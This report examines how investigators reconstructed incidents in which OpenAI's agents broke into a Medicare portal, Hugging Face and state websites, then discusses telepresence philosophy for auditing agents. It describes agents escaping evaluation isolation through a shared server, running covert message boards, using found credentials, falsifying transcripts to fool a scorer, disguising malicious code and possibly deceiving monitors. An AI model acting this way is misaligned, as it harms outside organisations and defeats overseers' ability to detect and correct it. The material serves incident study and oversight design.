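The agency had good reason to ask for details, because part of the notice turned out to be wrong. OpenAI wrote on 10 September that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but its statement of 28 September lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. A developer's notice therefore needs the same checks as an agent's own report.

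### What the Australian inquiry established

A parliamentary committee on AI questioned OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, in Sydney on 6 October. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026), he said OpenAI gave late notice because it wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected, but he now thinks it is better to tell them early, with partial information. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI had already apologised for how it handled its response.

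Kwon also agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI hadn't sent the email. He can't know whether the agency's staff would eventually have found it, but they hadn't in almost 83 days. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had promised in September that the government's own investigation would examine why its systems had failed to detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

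The federal police told the inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a separate rapid review, which include requiring companies to report such incidents within a set time. HeadTopics reports that the time limit is unclear.

A reporting deadline would have shortened only part of the delay. If the law had required OpenAI to report the access within three days of documenting it, the email would have reached Services Australia by 15 August, more than three weeks earlier than it did. That could still have been eight weeks after the break-in, because a reporting deadline can start only after someone notices something.

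The same problem occurred later in New South Wales, where OpenAI's agents accessed non-public data about past bushfires on a state website in June. OpenAI discovered this on 29 September and told the state government after a 48-hour review, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026). Compared with the Medicare case, notification was faster (about two days instead of at least 28), but detection was slower (at least 91 days).

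### Why records can lie unread for weeks

OpenAI had the records of the Medicare run for up to 55 days before anyone noticed what was in them. The run was one of billions. In training, a developer mostly needs the score for each attempt, and an agent that breaks into a portal to find the right statistic may score as well as one that finds it honestly.

No team of people could read everything afterwards either. OpenAI has about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of records to review. Zakon.kz's *ИИ-агенты атаковали сайты* reports the company's estimate that one person would need about 66 million years to read that much plain English text at 240 words a minute without a break. OpenAI therefore has AI models do most of the reading, which takes around 7,000 dedicated processors and costs more than 500,000 US dollars a day. Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations*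 says the review will probably take months. Three months at that rate would cost about 45 million dollars.

Few companies would spend this much on a search without a strong reason to suspect something, so large searches tend to begin after something else has pointed to a problem. OpenAI started its review because of Hugging Face, AISI scanned its old transcripts because of a network alert, and Anthropic searched its past runs because of OpenAI's disclosure. If the agents had left Hugging Face alone, the records of the Medicare run might still be unread.

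Once a search has found something, the case may have to wait again. *What Also Happened*, by the blogger thezvi, cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were together looking into tens of thousands of security incidents. A single team that spent 48 hours on each, as OpenAI did for New South Wales, would need more than 50 years for 10,000 of them. OpenAI began with cases where its models may have bypassed an outsider's security controls, disrupted an online service or otherwise harmed an outsider. It had notified more than 100 organisations by early October, though a notice doesn't necessarily mean an agent broke in.

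### What automated review can change

The main advantage of automated review is that it can cover every run. With a 1% sample, a single bad run has a 99% chance of being missed. If a program reads every run and catches 90% of the bad ones, that chance falls to 10%. The program can also review a run within minutes of the action instead of weeks later.

OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have detected the Medicare access and called in staff for an urgent review. An outside auditor could test this by giving the monitor the June transcript along with many ordinary ones, then checking whether it flags the June transcript and how many of the others it flags by mistake. Even a good result would be limited evidence that the monitor would catch the next incident, because OpenAI strengthened its monitoring after learning what happened in this one.

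The agent's own reasoning can mislead an automated reviewer. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated AISI's test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was targeting were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that such justifications could make monitoring harder, as the model's reasoning did for Anthropic's own monitor. A sensible arrangement would have one program judge only the tool calls and their results, and another read the whole transcript.

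A developer can't settle some questions from its own records, however well a program reads them. In another of the Australian cases, OpenAI's agents found an exposed access key and used it to query a reporting system of the Victorian health department. The records show the queries, but OpenAI said it was unclear whether the agents were allowed to make them. That depends on the access policies of the agency that runs the system. The agency can answer that question much better than the developer can, which is another reason for the developer to contact it before finishing its own review.

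## How much of the Hugging Face attack could investigators reconstruct?

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a good test of how well investigators can reconstruct what AI agents did. Hugging Face, OpenAI and an outside team from METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research all reconstructed the attack, partly from different records. Their accounts agree on whose agents attacked and on the main dates. They are weaker on the agents' motives, and several statements about events inside OpenAI are supported only by OpenAI's own account.

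The attack grew out of ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to break into a target program through one particular weakness. OpenAI explains in its technical report that it had tried to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, but they installed software from a shared server, Artifactory. The agents used this server to leave each other messages and get onto the internet. They then took over a sandbox that a customer had rented from the cloud company Modal, and used it to break into Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

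| Investigator | Main records | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Its own platform's logs, and some of the agents' logs from the Modal sandbox | The agents' transcripts, and their activity inside OpenAI |
| OpenAI | Transcripts, security alerts, the contents of Artifactory | Hugging Face's logs, apart from what Hugging Face passed on |
| METR and Redwood Research | About 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board, both supplied by OpenAI | Direct access to OpenAI's systems, and nearly everything outside 7 to 13 July |

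### Logs from another company's sandbox

Hugging Face detected the break-in itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, credits the detection to a program that uses language models to pick out real threats among security warnings. When the disclosure was published, the company had a log of more than 17,000 events but didn't know which model was behind them.

Much of that log came from a machine that Hugging Face didn't own. The company retrieved some of the agents' logs from the Modal sandbox while it was fighting off the attack. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the summary of the company's later technical timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 clusters between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July.

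Hugging Face linked these actions to the commands the agents had run and then looked for their effects in its own platform's logs. This step matters because the agents had administrator rights on the sandbox and could have altered its logs. The summary doesn't give how many actions had a match in the platform's logs.

noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* lists the recovered actions by day: 3,779 on 9 July, 1,135 on 10 July, 7,677 on 11 July, 3,892 on 12 July and 1,130 on 13 July. More than a quarter of them date from 9 and 10 July, before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems, when most of their activity was elsewhere.

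The total also includes only the actions that investigators recovered. The disclosure of 16 July called the log "full", but the later summary refers to "some of the agent logs" and to actions that the company was "able to recover". Nobody has published an estimate of how many actions are missing. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face also had to clarify that the stated length of the attack, four and a half days, covered the whole recovered campaign, and that the agents had spent less time inside its own systems.

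Hugging Face relied on AI for much of this analysis. It first tried commercial models, but the requests contained real attack commands, so the models' safety filters blocked them. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen passwords in the logs inside the company. With the model's help, Hugging Face reconstructed the timeline in hours instead of days and deciphered most of what the agents had encrypted. Neither the disclosure nor the summary includes an error rate for the model's work.

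### From the alert of 27 June to the attribution of 20 July

Around 26 May, about six weeks before the break-in, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board and noticed some forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected something in the research environment scanning other machines for open network connections. Staff traced the scan to an ExploitGym evaluation and concluded, largely correctly, that its agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. However, the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

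They had missed a more serious event from the day before, when agents obtained administrator rights on Artifactory. OpenAI found out only on 5 July, after the agents' heavy use had made the server unavailable. The company took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July with a fresh copy of Artifactory. The leaders responsible for incident response still didn't realise how much the agents had been communicating, although the staff on call had identified the message board eight days earlier. By 8 July the agents had built a new message board.

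When Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, OpenAI didn't connect it with its own agents. It contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether the attacker had reached any of OpenAI's data.

On 19 July, OpenAI received an alert about unusual activity on its own infrastructure, which it says played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. While investigating, staff found that agents had been keeping files in an account at an outside storage service, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among those files and told Hugging Face. OpenAI wanted Hugging Face to revoke the credentials but learned that they had already been revoked (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

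The two companies then compared what they had and found three matches:

- Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials because its attacker had taken them.
- The network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server appeared in Hugging Face's investigation.
- So did the same account at Organization 1.

A single match might have had another explanation. Another attacker could have found some of the Hugging Face credentials on the public internet, as the agents did, and an outsider who had broken into OpenAI could have used its server. All three matches together are much harder to explain without OpenAI's agents, and the transcripts later removed any serious doubt.

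The attribution came 23 days after the alert of 27 June and four days after Hugging Face's announcement. OpenAI might have made the attribution sooner if it had searched its transcripts for mentions of Hugging Face on 16 July. It later used a similar search to collect transcripts for the outside team. Hugging Face's logs contained the name of OpenAI's server, so the company may also have had a clue for longer than it realised, but it isn't clear when it found the name.

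### Six days at OpenAI

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices during three two-day visits. Their 2026 paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

The investigators needed all three visits because they didn't have enough data at first. They began at the end of July with about 80 transcripts OpenAI had selected and received about 200 more during the visit. They got the complete message board only late on the last day. On 3 August they proposed a broader set of data that would let them check whether they had seen everything relevant. They also offered to continue with the existing data as long as they could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose the second option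 because collecting the rest of the data would take too long.

During the second visit, on 5 and 6 August, the investigators tested how large the gaps in their transcripts were. They took 15 messages about the attack from a random sample and looked for the agents that had written them. Only three of the messages came from agents in the transcripts. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six, and its larger test suggested that the transcripts covered about 30% of the activity. It then collected nearly 1,200 transcripts with a simple search for agents that had used the board, and invited the investigators back for 15 and 16 August. Some were already in the earlier set, so the total was about 1,300.

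The larger set changed the findings. Until the third visit, the investigators had thought "PHASEONE" on the board referred to a stage of some project, but it was part of an agent's name, and one agent with that name had organised much of the other agents' work. They also learned only on the third visit that agents had falsified parts of some transcripts.

Investigators also had to piece together the message board. It was stored in a cache area of Artifactory with about 20 million files and folders, about 1.2 million of which had names starting with the two letters that agents used to mark their messages. Most of these were fragments, because agents had to split each file they shared into hundreds or thousands of entries. After joining the fragments, Wijk and colleagues identified about 6,000 files and 63,000 other messages. They estimate that the remaining entries contain a few thousand more,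 which brings the total to over 70,000 messages and files. Counting each entry as a message would have overstated this total about seventeenfold.

### How the investigators estimated missing times

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said recovering those would take too much time and computing power, so Wijk and colleagues had to estimate them.

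The investigators estimated when each step happened by finding moments when an agent had learned the real time, for example by reading the machine's clock, and spacing the steps in between evenly. If an agent read 14:00 on the clock and 14:30 ten steps later, the method would assign three minutes to each step. If the fourth step had actually taken 20 minutes, the estimated times for the steps just after it would be too early.

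The investigators tested the method by hiding a known time and estimating it from its neighbours. In about 139,000 such tests, half the errors were under about 12 seconds, 99.8% were under five minutes, and the largest was about nine hours. But known times tend to occur close together, so the tests mostly covered the parts of the transcripts where times are easy to estimate.

They also asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions. The agent had seen the time at ten of them, and the estimates for these were only seconds off. The other ten fell between such moments, and the estimates were within a few minutes. These results are encouraging, but a method that failed on a quarter of the in-between actions would still get all ten right about 6% of the time. The check also didn't cover the beginnings and ends of transcripts, where the method is weakest.

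The estimated times are accurate enough to establish the main sequence of events. On 11 July, one agent first got a Hugging Face server to disclose data at about 04:40, and another first ran its own commands there at about 16:00. An error of a few minutes wouldn't change the order of those events, but it could easily change the order of actions a minute apart. When two agents acted that close together, investigators can't tell which had an idea first unless one refers to the other. One estimate placed an agent's experiment before the message board existed, which the investigators think was a mistake.

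### Tracing 100 messages to their writers

Hugging Face could count only the actions it had recovered. Wijk and colleagues could also estimate how much they were missing, because they had the messages on the board and a separate record, the transcripts, of the actions that had written them. They randomly chose 100 messages from 7 to 13 July, excluding files, and had an AI agent search every transcript for each message's writer.

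| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the action that wrote the message | 93 |
| Found the likely agent, but its transcript ended before the message | 3 |
| Found the agent, but a reset had erased that part of its transcript | 2 |
| Found the likely agent but not the action, for no known reason | 1 |
| Found an agent whose script had probably written the message | 1 |
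| Found no agent | 1 |

These published figures add up to 101, so one of them must be wrong, but this hardly affects the result.

The search found a likely writer for all but one of the 100 messages sampled, so Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. A sample of that size gives reasonable support for "over 95%". If 5% of the messages had come from agents outside the dataset, the chance of finding at most one of them in the sample would be about 4%.

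The investigators also estimate that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity. This figure is lower because the dataset can include an agent but be missing part of its transcript. They found 93 of the 100 actions they looked for, so the true share is plausibly between about 86% and 97%.

Some of the missing parts of the transcripts were lost in resets, which returned an agent's machine to an earlier state. A reset erased the agent's recent memory and the matching part of its transcript, but its messages stayed on the board. The two messages in the sample that were erased from the transcript this way came from the same agent, which remarked in its chain of thought that it didn't remember writing messages it saw on the board.

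A separate calculation, based on how long resets lasted, first gave a loss of 7.5%. The investigators lowered this to 3 or 4%, but OpenAI redacted their reasons, so outside readers can't check the correction.

A more basic limit of the test is that we would expect a high rate of matches even if other agents had attacked Hugging Face without ever using the board. The sample came from the board, and OpenAI had selected most of the transcripts because they mentioned it. Agents also communicated elsewhere, including through an outside service. OpenAI estimates that the board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages that agents sent through Artifactory. Wijk and colleagues found this estimate plausible but didn't check it carefully.

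### Falsified transcripts

The agents falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts to deceive an automatic scorer that they thought would check them for cheating. OpenAI wasn't using such a scorer, but the investigators were relying on the transcripts.

All the falsifications that Wijk and colleagues found were small experiments and easy to recognise. There were probably somewhat more, because the AI program that searched for them missed at least one case the investigators knew about. A skilful falsification might leave no visible sign. The investigators think it unlikely that there were any like this, because they would then have expected to find some attempts of intermediate skill, and they found none. This argument is sensible but applies only to the period they studied, and by 19 July agents had gained much more control over OpenAI's infrastructure.

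That later period matters because OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July. The investigators saw agents try to delete or change messages before 14 July and saw none succeed, but they can't rule out that an agent succeeded on 19 July, the day before the copy. A tamper-evident log with an outside witness could have shown whether anyone had later changed the messages.

### AI analysts from the same model family as the attackers

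Many of the 1,300 transcripts were longer than two million tokens. That is about 1.5 million words, which a person would need about 100 hours to read. The investigators therefore delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of computing that OpenAI provided for free. Safety filters hindered the analysis at first, as they did at Hugging Face, but in this case OpenAI could switch them off.

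The AI analysts searched the whole dataset for 12 kinds of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face or deceiving people, and wrote well over a thousand pages. Wijk and colleagues read selected passages and checked what they could, but they didn't have time to read some of the analyses properly.

The investigators caught several errors. One analyst left out a large amount of data when it made a figure, and they didn't notice for some time. Another analyst described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators expect there are more errors they haven't found.

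The analysts also tended to accept the attackers' point of view. One agent had proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and given it a harmless-sounding description. The analyst that summarised this case didn't make clear that the agent had been deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the behaviour's seriousness, partly because the other agents on the board had approved it.

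This bias is especially troublesome when the analysts report finding little or nothing. For example, the investigators write that agents very rarely considered warning a human and never did. The search for such cases returned ten results, only three to six of them real. A person could reread those ten, but not the more than a thousand transcripts in which an analyst might have missed something.

The investigators also warn that they can't rule out that their analysts deliberately deceived them. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models involved in the attack and accounted for about 5% of the agents. It had knowingly cooperated with other agents in forbidden activity, and reading the transcripts might have made it more inclined to protect them. The investigators noticed no specific lie but aren't confident they would have noticed one.

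Repeating the most important searches with another company's model would have been the obvious check, although OpenAI might not have wanted to send its transcripts to a competitor. Hugging Face's analysis provides a partial check because it used GLM-5.2, which had no part in the attack. But it covers only actions on the sandbox and on Hugging Face's platform, so it can't confirm what the AI analysts reported about the agents' reasoning.

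The investigation would have been impossible in six days without AI. The investigators think a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but no team could have read all the transcripts by the end of August.

### The terms of the investigation

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions about the models, their instructions, their actions and their reasoning, including whether the test itself had contributed to the attack. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July. The agreement excluded several other subjects:

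- how the behaviour had arisen in training, and whether it was part of a wider pattern
- how much damage the attack did to security
- how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked

The agents' first message boards, which date from May, fell outside the period, as did their compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure after 13 July.

The investigators could ask for data but couldn't retrieve it themselves. They also couldn't query the research model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. So they couldn't replay the attack with small changes, as Anthropic did with the Mythos 5 run.

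OpenAI also had the right to remove any non-public information from the report. It allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' chains of thought, whereas the private version had more than 100. It commented on several drafts, and the investigators corrected errors and changed the emphasis and tone.

These terms are open to criticism because OpenAI had a strong interest in the result. It chose the period, supplied all the data and could remove passages that it didn't want to publish. When a subject isn't mentioned, readers can't easily tell whether the investigators found nothing, weren't allowed to look, or had to leave it out. The period is a particular problem because it excludes the days when agents had the most control over the systems that held the evidence.

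Wijk and colleagues make some of this criticism themselves. They admit that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators in future influenced their wording and redactions, but they stand by their factual claims. They took no payment apart from the free computing. They state at the start of their report that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the text says so, and they, rather than OpenAI, judged what was important. They also describe OpenAI as forthcoming and consider the investigation an excellent precedent.

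The history of the dataset supports part of this defence. On 3 August OpenAI had decided against collecting more data, but it collected a nearly complete set after the investigators wrote in their second draft that they might have missed important events. Being free to describe gaps in public evidently gave the investigators some influence. The defence is less convincing for questions of emphasis, such as how deceptive the agents seemed, because readers can't compare the published text with the earlier drafts. A future developer could also refuse to provide more data, which is one reason for proposals to make access compulsory.

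### What several sources confirm and what rests on OpenAI's word

The published accounts share sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate records would be. OpenAI's report draws partly on the outside investigation, which used OpenAI's data. Hugging Face's summary refers to OpenAI for the account of how the agents escaped. Willison's timeline comes from a talk that OpenAI gave at a security conference.

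| Claim | Evidence | How well supported |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | The three matches between the companies, and the transcripts | Separate records from two companies agree |
| Activity peaked on 11 July, and the attack ended on 13 July | Hugging Face's recovered actions, the message board and the transcripts | Separate records agree |
| About 700 agents took part | AI analysts' reading of OpenAI's transcripts | One dataset, read by outsiders |
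| The investigators missed no critical steps between 26 June and 6 July | OpenAI's statement, and one transcript | Almost entirely OpenAI's word |
| OpenAI gave the investigators unredacted transcripts | OpenAI's statement; the investigators noticed no redactions | Mostly OpenAI's word |
| The attack didn't affect OpenAI's customer data | OpenAI's statement | OpenAI's word |

For the days before 6 July, the investigators saw a single transcript and no messages from the board. OpenAI told them that switching to a new server had erased all the earlier messages. OpenAI's report adds that the company preserved the old server's storage, so some of those messages may still exist.

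OpenAI's account of 27 June also rests on the company's own word, but it is easier to believe because a company protecting its reputation would be unlikely to invent an alert that its staff had investigated and then let pass. That reason doesn't apply to the reassuring statements, such as the one about customer data. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to help validate its key findings, but CrowdStrike was working for OpenAI's side, as one of the experts assisting its lawyers.

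The accounts differ most on the motive. Hugging Face concluded that "the agent" had wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that hundreds of agents had taken part, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Many were already convinced that their tasks were impossible, and some of the tasks were. Hugging Face could see that the agents had opened five datasets apparently connected with the test, which fits either explanation. The transcripts are better evidence because they contain the agents' reasoning, though this is the agents' own account, mostly selected and summarised by AI analysts.

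Hugging Face and OpenAI could test the reconstruction further by drawing a random sample from the 17,600 recovered actions and looking for each one in OpenAI's transcripts. Wijk and colleagues don't list such a test among their main methods. Unlike the sample from the message board, this one could include actions by agents that attacked Hugging Face from the Modal sandbox without using the board. If nearly every action turned up in a transcript, readers would rely much less on OpenAI's word that its dataset was complete.

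## Is an agent present wherever its actions can be observed?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's machines, but some of their commands ran on a rented sandbox and on Hugging Face's servers. Only data travelled between these places, but it is natural to say that the agents "were in" all of them. An auditor who writes this in a report should know what it means and what evidence would support it. Researchers have discussed a similar question about people since 1980, when the computer scientist Marvin Minsky wrote about telepresence, the use of remote-controlled machines to handle objects elsewhere.

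### Telepresence as a feeling

Many later researchers used "telepresence", or simply "presence", to mean a feeling of being somewhere else. According to *Being Present*, Lombard and Ditton identified six aspects of it in 1997, including the sense of having been transported to another place. In *Telepresence*, Draper, Kaber and Usher found three definitions in the literature and considered the one about experience the most interesting.

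In *The Philosophy of Presence* (2005), the philosopher Luciano Floridi rejects the standard view of presence. As an example of that view, he quotes the International Society for Presence Research, which defines a person as present when technology produces or filters part of their experience, but part of their perception fails to register the technology's role. For instance, someone wearing a virtual-reality headset might have the impression of standing in a valley on Mars. Floridi describes this view as treating presence as "epistemic failure", a failure to know or perceive something.

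One of his objections concerns a surgeon who operates on a distant patient through a robot. If being present meant not noticing the technology, she would stop being present as soon as she noticed it, perhaps because the picture flickered, even though she would still be operating on the patient.

The standard view also excludes artificial agents, because its definition requires an experience and Floridi assumed that no machine had subjective experiences. Yet one device can control another at a distance without any person taking part. This objection matters for AI agents because, if it holds, an auditor can ask where an agent acted without first settling whether it experiences anything.

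The view also includes too much. If being absorbed is enough, a reader of the *Odyssey* is present both on the island where Odysseus tells his story and on the Cyclops' island that he describes. Floridi thinks "presence" can only be a metaphor here.

His last objection is that the standard view can't explain absence. A remote surgeon whose connection fails is no longer present in the operating theatre, however absorbed she was a moment earlier. A good definition should cover such interruptions.

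These objections are convincing about where somebody acts, but less so about how somebody feels, which is what many of the researchers wanted to study. The society's definition allows that people usually know they are using technology while part of their perception overlooks it, so the surgeon could meet the definition during most of the operation. Floridi accepts that the feeling of "as if I were there" deserves study, but thinks it needs its own concepts.

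Biocca (2001, *Inserting the presence of mind into a philosophy of presence*) had already complained that some accounts of presence were too general to support testable theories of perception. A psychologist could make the same complaint about Floridi's account, but an auditor doesn't need a theory of perception and can use a more general account.

### What a motion detector registers

Floridi argues that it makes no sense to call something present or absent without saying for which observer and at what level of abstraction. A level of abstraction is a set of typed variables, quantities or features that each take a certain kind of value, and it determines what the observer can access. The unaided senses provide one level of abstraction, and a microscope or a Geiger counter provides another.

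His main example is a motion detector in a garden. Older detectors had a single variable, movement, so a swinging branch could set off the alarm. Newer ones also check for infrared radiation, which people feel as heat.

| Object in the garden | Older detector: movement | Newer detector: movement and infrared |
|---|---|---|
| A walking cat | Present | Present |
| A swinging branch | Present | Absent |
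| A stone | Absent | Absent |

The branch and the stone are both in the garden, of course. "Absent" here means only that the detector doesn't register them.

Floridi distinguishes two ways of being present. Something may be present because it acts or changes, like a subatomic particle that scientists know only by its effects, or because it has properties that the observer can register, like a sofa in a room. A candle flame is present in both ways.

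On this point Floridi differs from Zahorik and Jenison, who drew on the philosopher Martin Heidegger and the psychologist James Gibson in 1998 to equate presence with "successfully supported action in the environment". Floridi objects that a thing can be present without doing anything, as the sofa is. The two accounts also seem to differ about failed actions. Taken literally, Zahorik and Jenison's phrase would exclude the sub-agent's first order in the purchasing case, because the supplier refused it. Floridi's account includes that order, provided the supplier's system can register refused orders. His account is more useful to an auditor, who needs to know about failed attempts too.

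Floridi leaves unclear whether something must satisfy one variable or all of them to count as present. He writes that to be present is to be the value of a typed variable, which suggests that one is enough. But he counts the swinging branch as absent because it fails the newer detector's infrared test, even though it satisfies the movement variable. If something had to satisfy every variable, a sub-agent would be absent from a log that recorded its tool call and the time but not the price. It seems better to say, field by field, what the log contains.

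### When something is also somewhere else

Floridi bases his definition of telepresence on this. Something that is observable in a local space at some level of abstraction is also telepresent in a remote space if and only if it is observable there too, at some level of abstraction. The two levels may differ. For example, people near the surgeon can see her face and hands, while people near the patient can observe only the robot's movements.

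The definition excludes readers of *War and Peace* and viewers of *Casablanca*, because nobody in those stories can observe them. Television viewers aren't telepresent in the studio either, unless they phone in and take part. The definition also includes people in chat rooms and online games, and machines that control other machines.

Bourdon's historical chapter *Telepresence* draws the boundary more widely, extending the term to newspapers, letters, the telegraph and certain paintings. That is reasonable in a history of how people have felt close to someone far away, but it would be unhelpful in an investigation, where an agent that has only read about a supplier must not count as having been in contact with it.

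For Floridi, presence also comes in degrees. It ranges from weak, where an observer can barely detect something by one of its properties, to strong, where an agent can act in the remote space, observe what happens and respond.

### Cameras, radar and the direction of presence

Someone who watches a distant street through a camera fails Floridi's test for being present there, because nobody in the street can observe them. Yet the viewer may feel present, and many people would call this telepresence, so cameras, radar and satellites seem to be a counterexample to the test.

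Floridi argues that this result is correct. If you knock down the wall between your room and the next, you are in a larger room, not telepresent in the next one. He thinks a camera works similarly. If someone lengthened it an inch at a time until it reached far beyond the room, he argues, the viewer would not become telepresent at any distance.

Floridi's second argument proves less than he suggests. One could also lengthen a surgeon's scalpel an inch at a time until it reached another city, with no obvious point at which she became telepresent. Yet he insists that the distant surgeon is telepresent. She differs from the viewer in that people near the patient can observe what she does.

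Floridi adds that the camera does make the street present to the viewer, which he calls backward presence. He calls it forward presence when something is observable in the remote space. The scientists who controlled the Opportunity rover were forward present on Mars, since they could act there. A map from the mission made a mineral on Mars, hematite, backward present to people on Earth. People who only looked at the pictures were not present on Mars, just as Galileo was not present on Jupiter's moons when he saw them through his telescope.

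An operator who acts at a distance and sees the results has both kinds of presence, so she can correct her movements. The word "local", like "here", refers to a different space depending on who is speaking, so an auditor should name the machines instead.

A visitor to a website can be forward present on its server by Floridi's own definition, though perhaps only as a network address and a time, because each page download starts with a request that the server can log. This makes Floridi's treatment of web browsing harder to accept. He compares the viewer's mistake to the feeling of travelling from site to site, when the browser is really downloading pages to the user's own computer. An agent that "only reads" a website can also be forward present on the server, which is one reason to look for it in the site's records.

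The distinction between forward and backward presence also changes how Floridi thinks about privacy. He suggests that a breach of privacy is more like an abduction, in which the observer copies information that partly makes a person who they are and moves it into a space the observer controls. Where the person was at the time makes no difference, so they can object to surveillance even in a public street. The usual comparison with trespassing doesn't explain that objection, because the street isn't theirs. Floridi cites a 2003 estimate in *The Economist* that cameras recorded the average Briton 300 times a day.

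The comparison with abduction is strained, because the person in the street keeps the information and can walk on. Still, it helps explain something that the idea of trespass does not. Everyone nearby can see what a shopper buys, but a record lets someone else examine the purchase later without the shopper knowing. An agent's transcript likewise lets others read the users' messages it contains without those users knowing.

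### Knowledge at a distance

Backward presence gives an observer information, but the information may be false. *The Robot in the Garden* (Goldberg, 2000) calls the study of knowledge acquired at a distance "telepistemology". In 1994, Goldberg and his colleagues put a robot online that visitors could use to dig for objects in a sandbox. One visitor wrote that he didn't believe the robot was real and that the site would be easy to fake. Goldberg agreed that it would be. Some supposedly live internet cameras turned out to be showing old recordings.

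Goldberg also helped to build the Telegarden, a garden in an Austrian museum where people could plant and water seeds by controlling a robot over the internet. He uses it to show that even a true and well-supported belief may not be knowledge. Suppose an expert persuades a visitor that the garden is a forgery. The visitor presses the "water" button and believes that no garden is getting water. The garden is real, but the robot's tank happens to be empty that day, so the visitor's belief is true only by luck.

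An auditor could make the same mistake. Someone might tell the auditor that a supplier's website is a simulation, and the auditor might conclude that the agent bought nothing. In fact the website is real, and the agent bought nothing because the supplier refused the order. The auditor reached the correct conclusion for the wrong reason, and may well get the next case wrong.

The philosophers in Goldberg's book disagree about how serious such problems are. In Goldberg's summary, Hubert Dreyfus thinks that new technologies for acting at a distance revive Descartes's doubts about whether we can trust our senses. Jeff Malpas goes further and argues that knowledge is so closely connected with physical place that "mediated knowledge" is a contradiction. Alvin Goldman replies that a remote device can give us knowledge just as a thermometer can, provided it produces true beliefs and would not produce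 false ones in the other situations we need to consider. How many situations we need to consider may depend on how serious an error would be.

Goldman's position is the most useful for judging logs. It avoids Malpas's conclusion, which would make almost all auditing impossible, and the auditor can apply it by asking whether the log would have been different if the agent had ordered something else. A log that doesn't record tool results would have been the same even if the price had been different. The company can also test the log by placing a small order of its own through the agent's tools and checking whether the order appears in the log. Goldberg takes a similar point from the philosopher Ian Hacking, that we trust what we see through a microscope partly because we can move the cell and watch it respond.

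Bazac (2022), in *Tele-detection and Tele-presence*, is more reluctant than Floridi to say that instruments make distant objects present. In her view, instruments make an object visible, but it is not fully present unless we can perceive it directly. Much of the disagreement is about the word "present", since Bazac requires a richness of experience that Floridi deliberately leaves out. Her point is still a useful warning that a few measured values are not the whole object.

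### "Observable" or "observed"?

Floridi didn't consistently say whether something must be observable or actually observed to be present. The preprint's subtitle is *From Epistemic Failure to Successful Observability*, but the version published in the journal *Presence* has *From Epistemic Failure to Successful Observation*, according to the university's record of the paper. Within the preprint, the definition requires that something be "observable", but the conclusion says that it is present if it is "successfully observed". Floridi used the term "successful observation" in his 2020 Italian book, according to Manna's *Il pensiero come relazione o intero semantico?* (2021).

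The difference between being observed and being observable matters when nobody is watching. OpenAI's agent ran commands and wrote files on the Medicare portal in June, but the agency didn't learn of this until September. If an agent only has to be observable to be present, this one was present in June whether or not anyone looked. Requiring an actual observer would imply, absurdly, that it wasn't present in the portal while it was running commands there.

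It isn't clear what equipment we should assume when we call an action "observable". Almost any action might be observable with a good enough instrument. But if we count only the equipment that was switched on, a burglar who cut the detector's cable could count as absent. An auditor can avoid this dispute by asking separately whether a system could have recorded the action, whether it did, and whether anybody read the record. For instance, if staff receive an alert and don't act on it, the system made a record but the staff failed to respond to it.

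Manna objects more generally that if every analysis takes place at some level of abstraction, Floridi's analysis of presence does too, and must therefore be partial. Manna fears that this could lead to a "constructionist relativism", in which concepts refer only to other concepts. He also insists that a thing must exist before anyone can analyse it.

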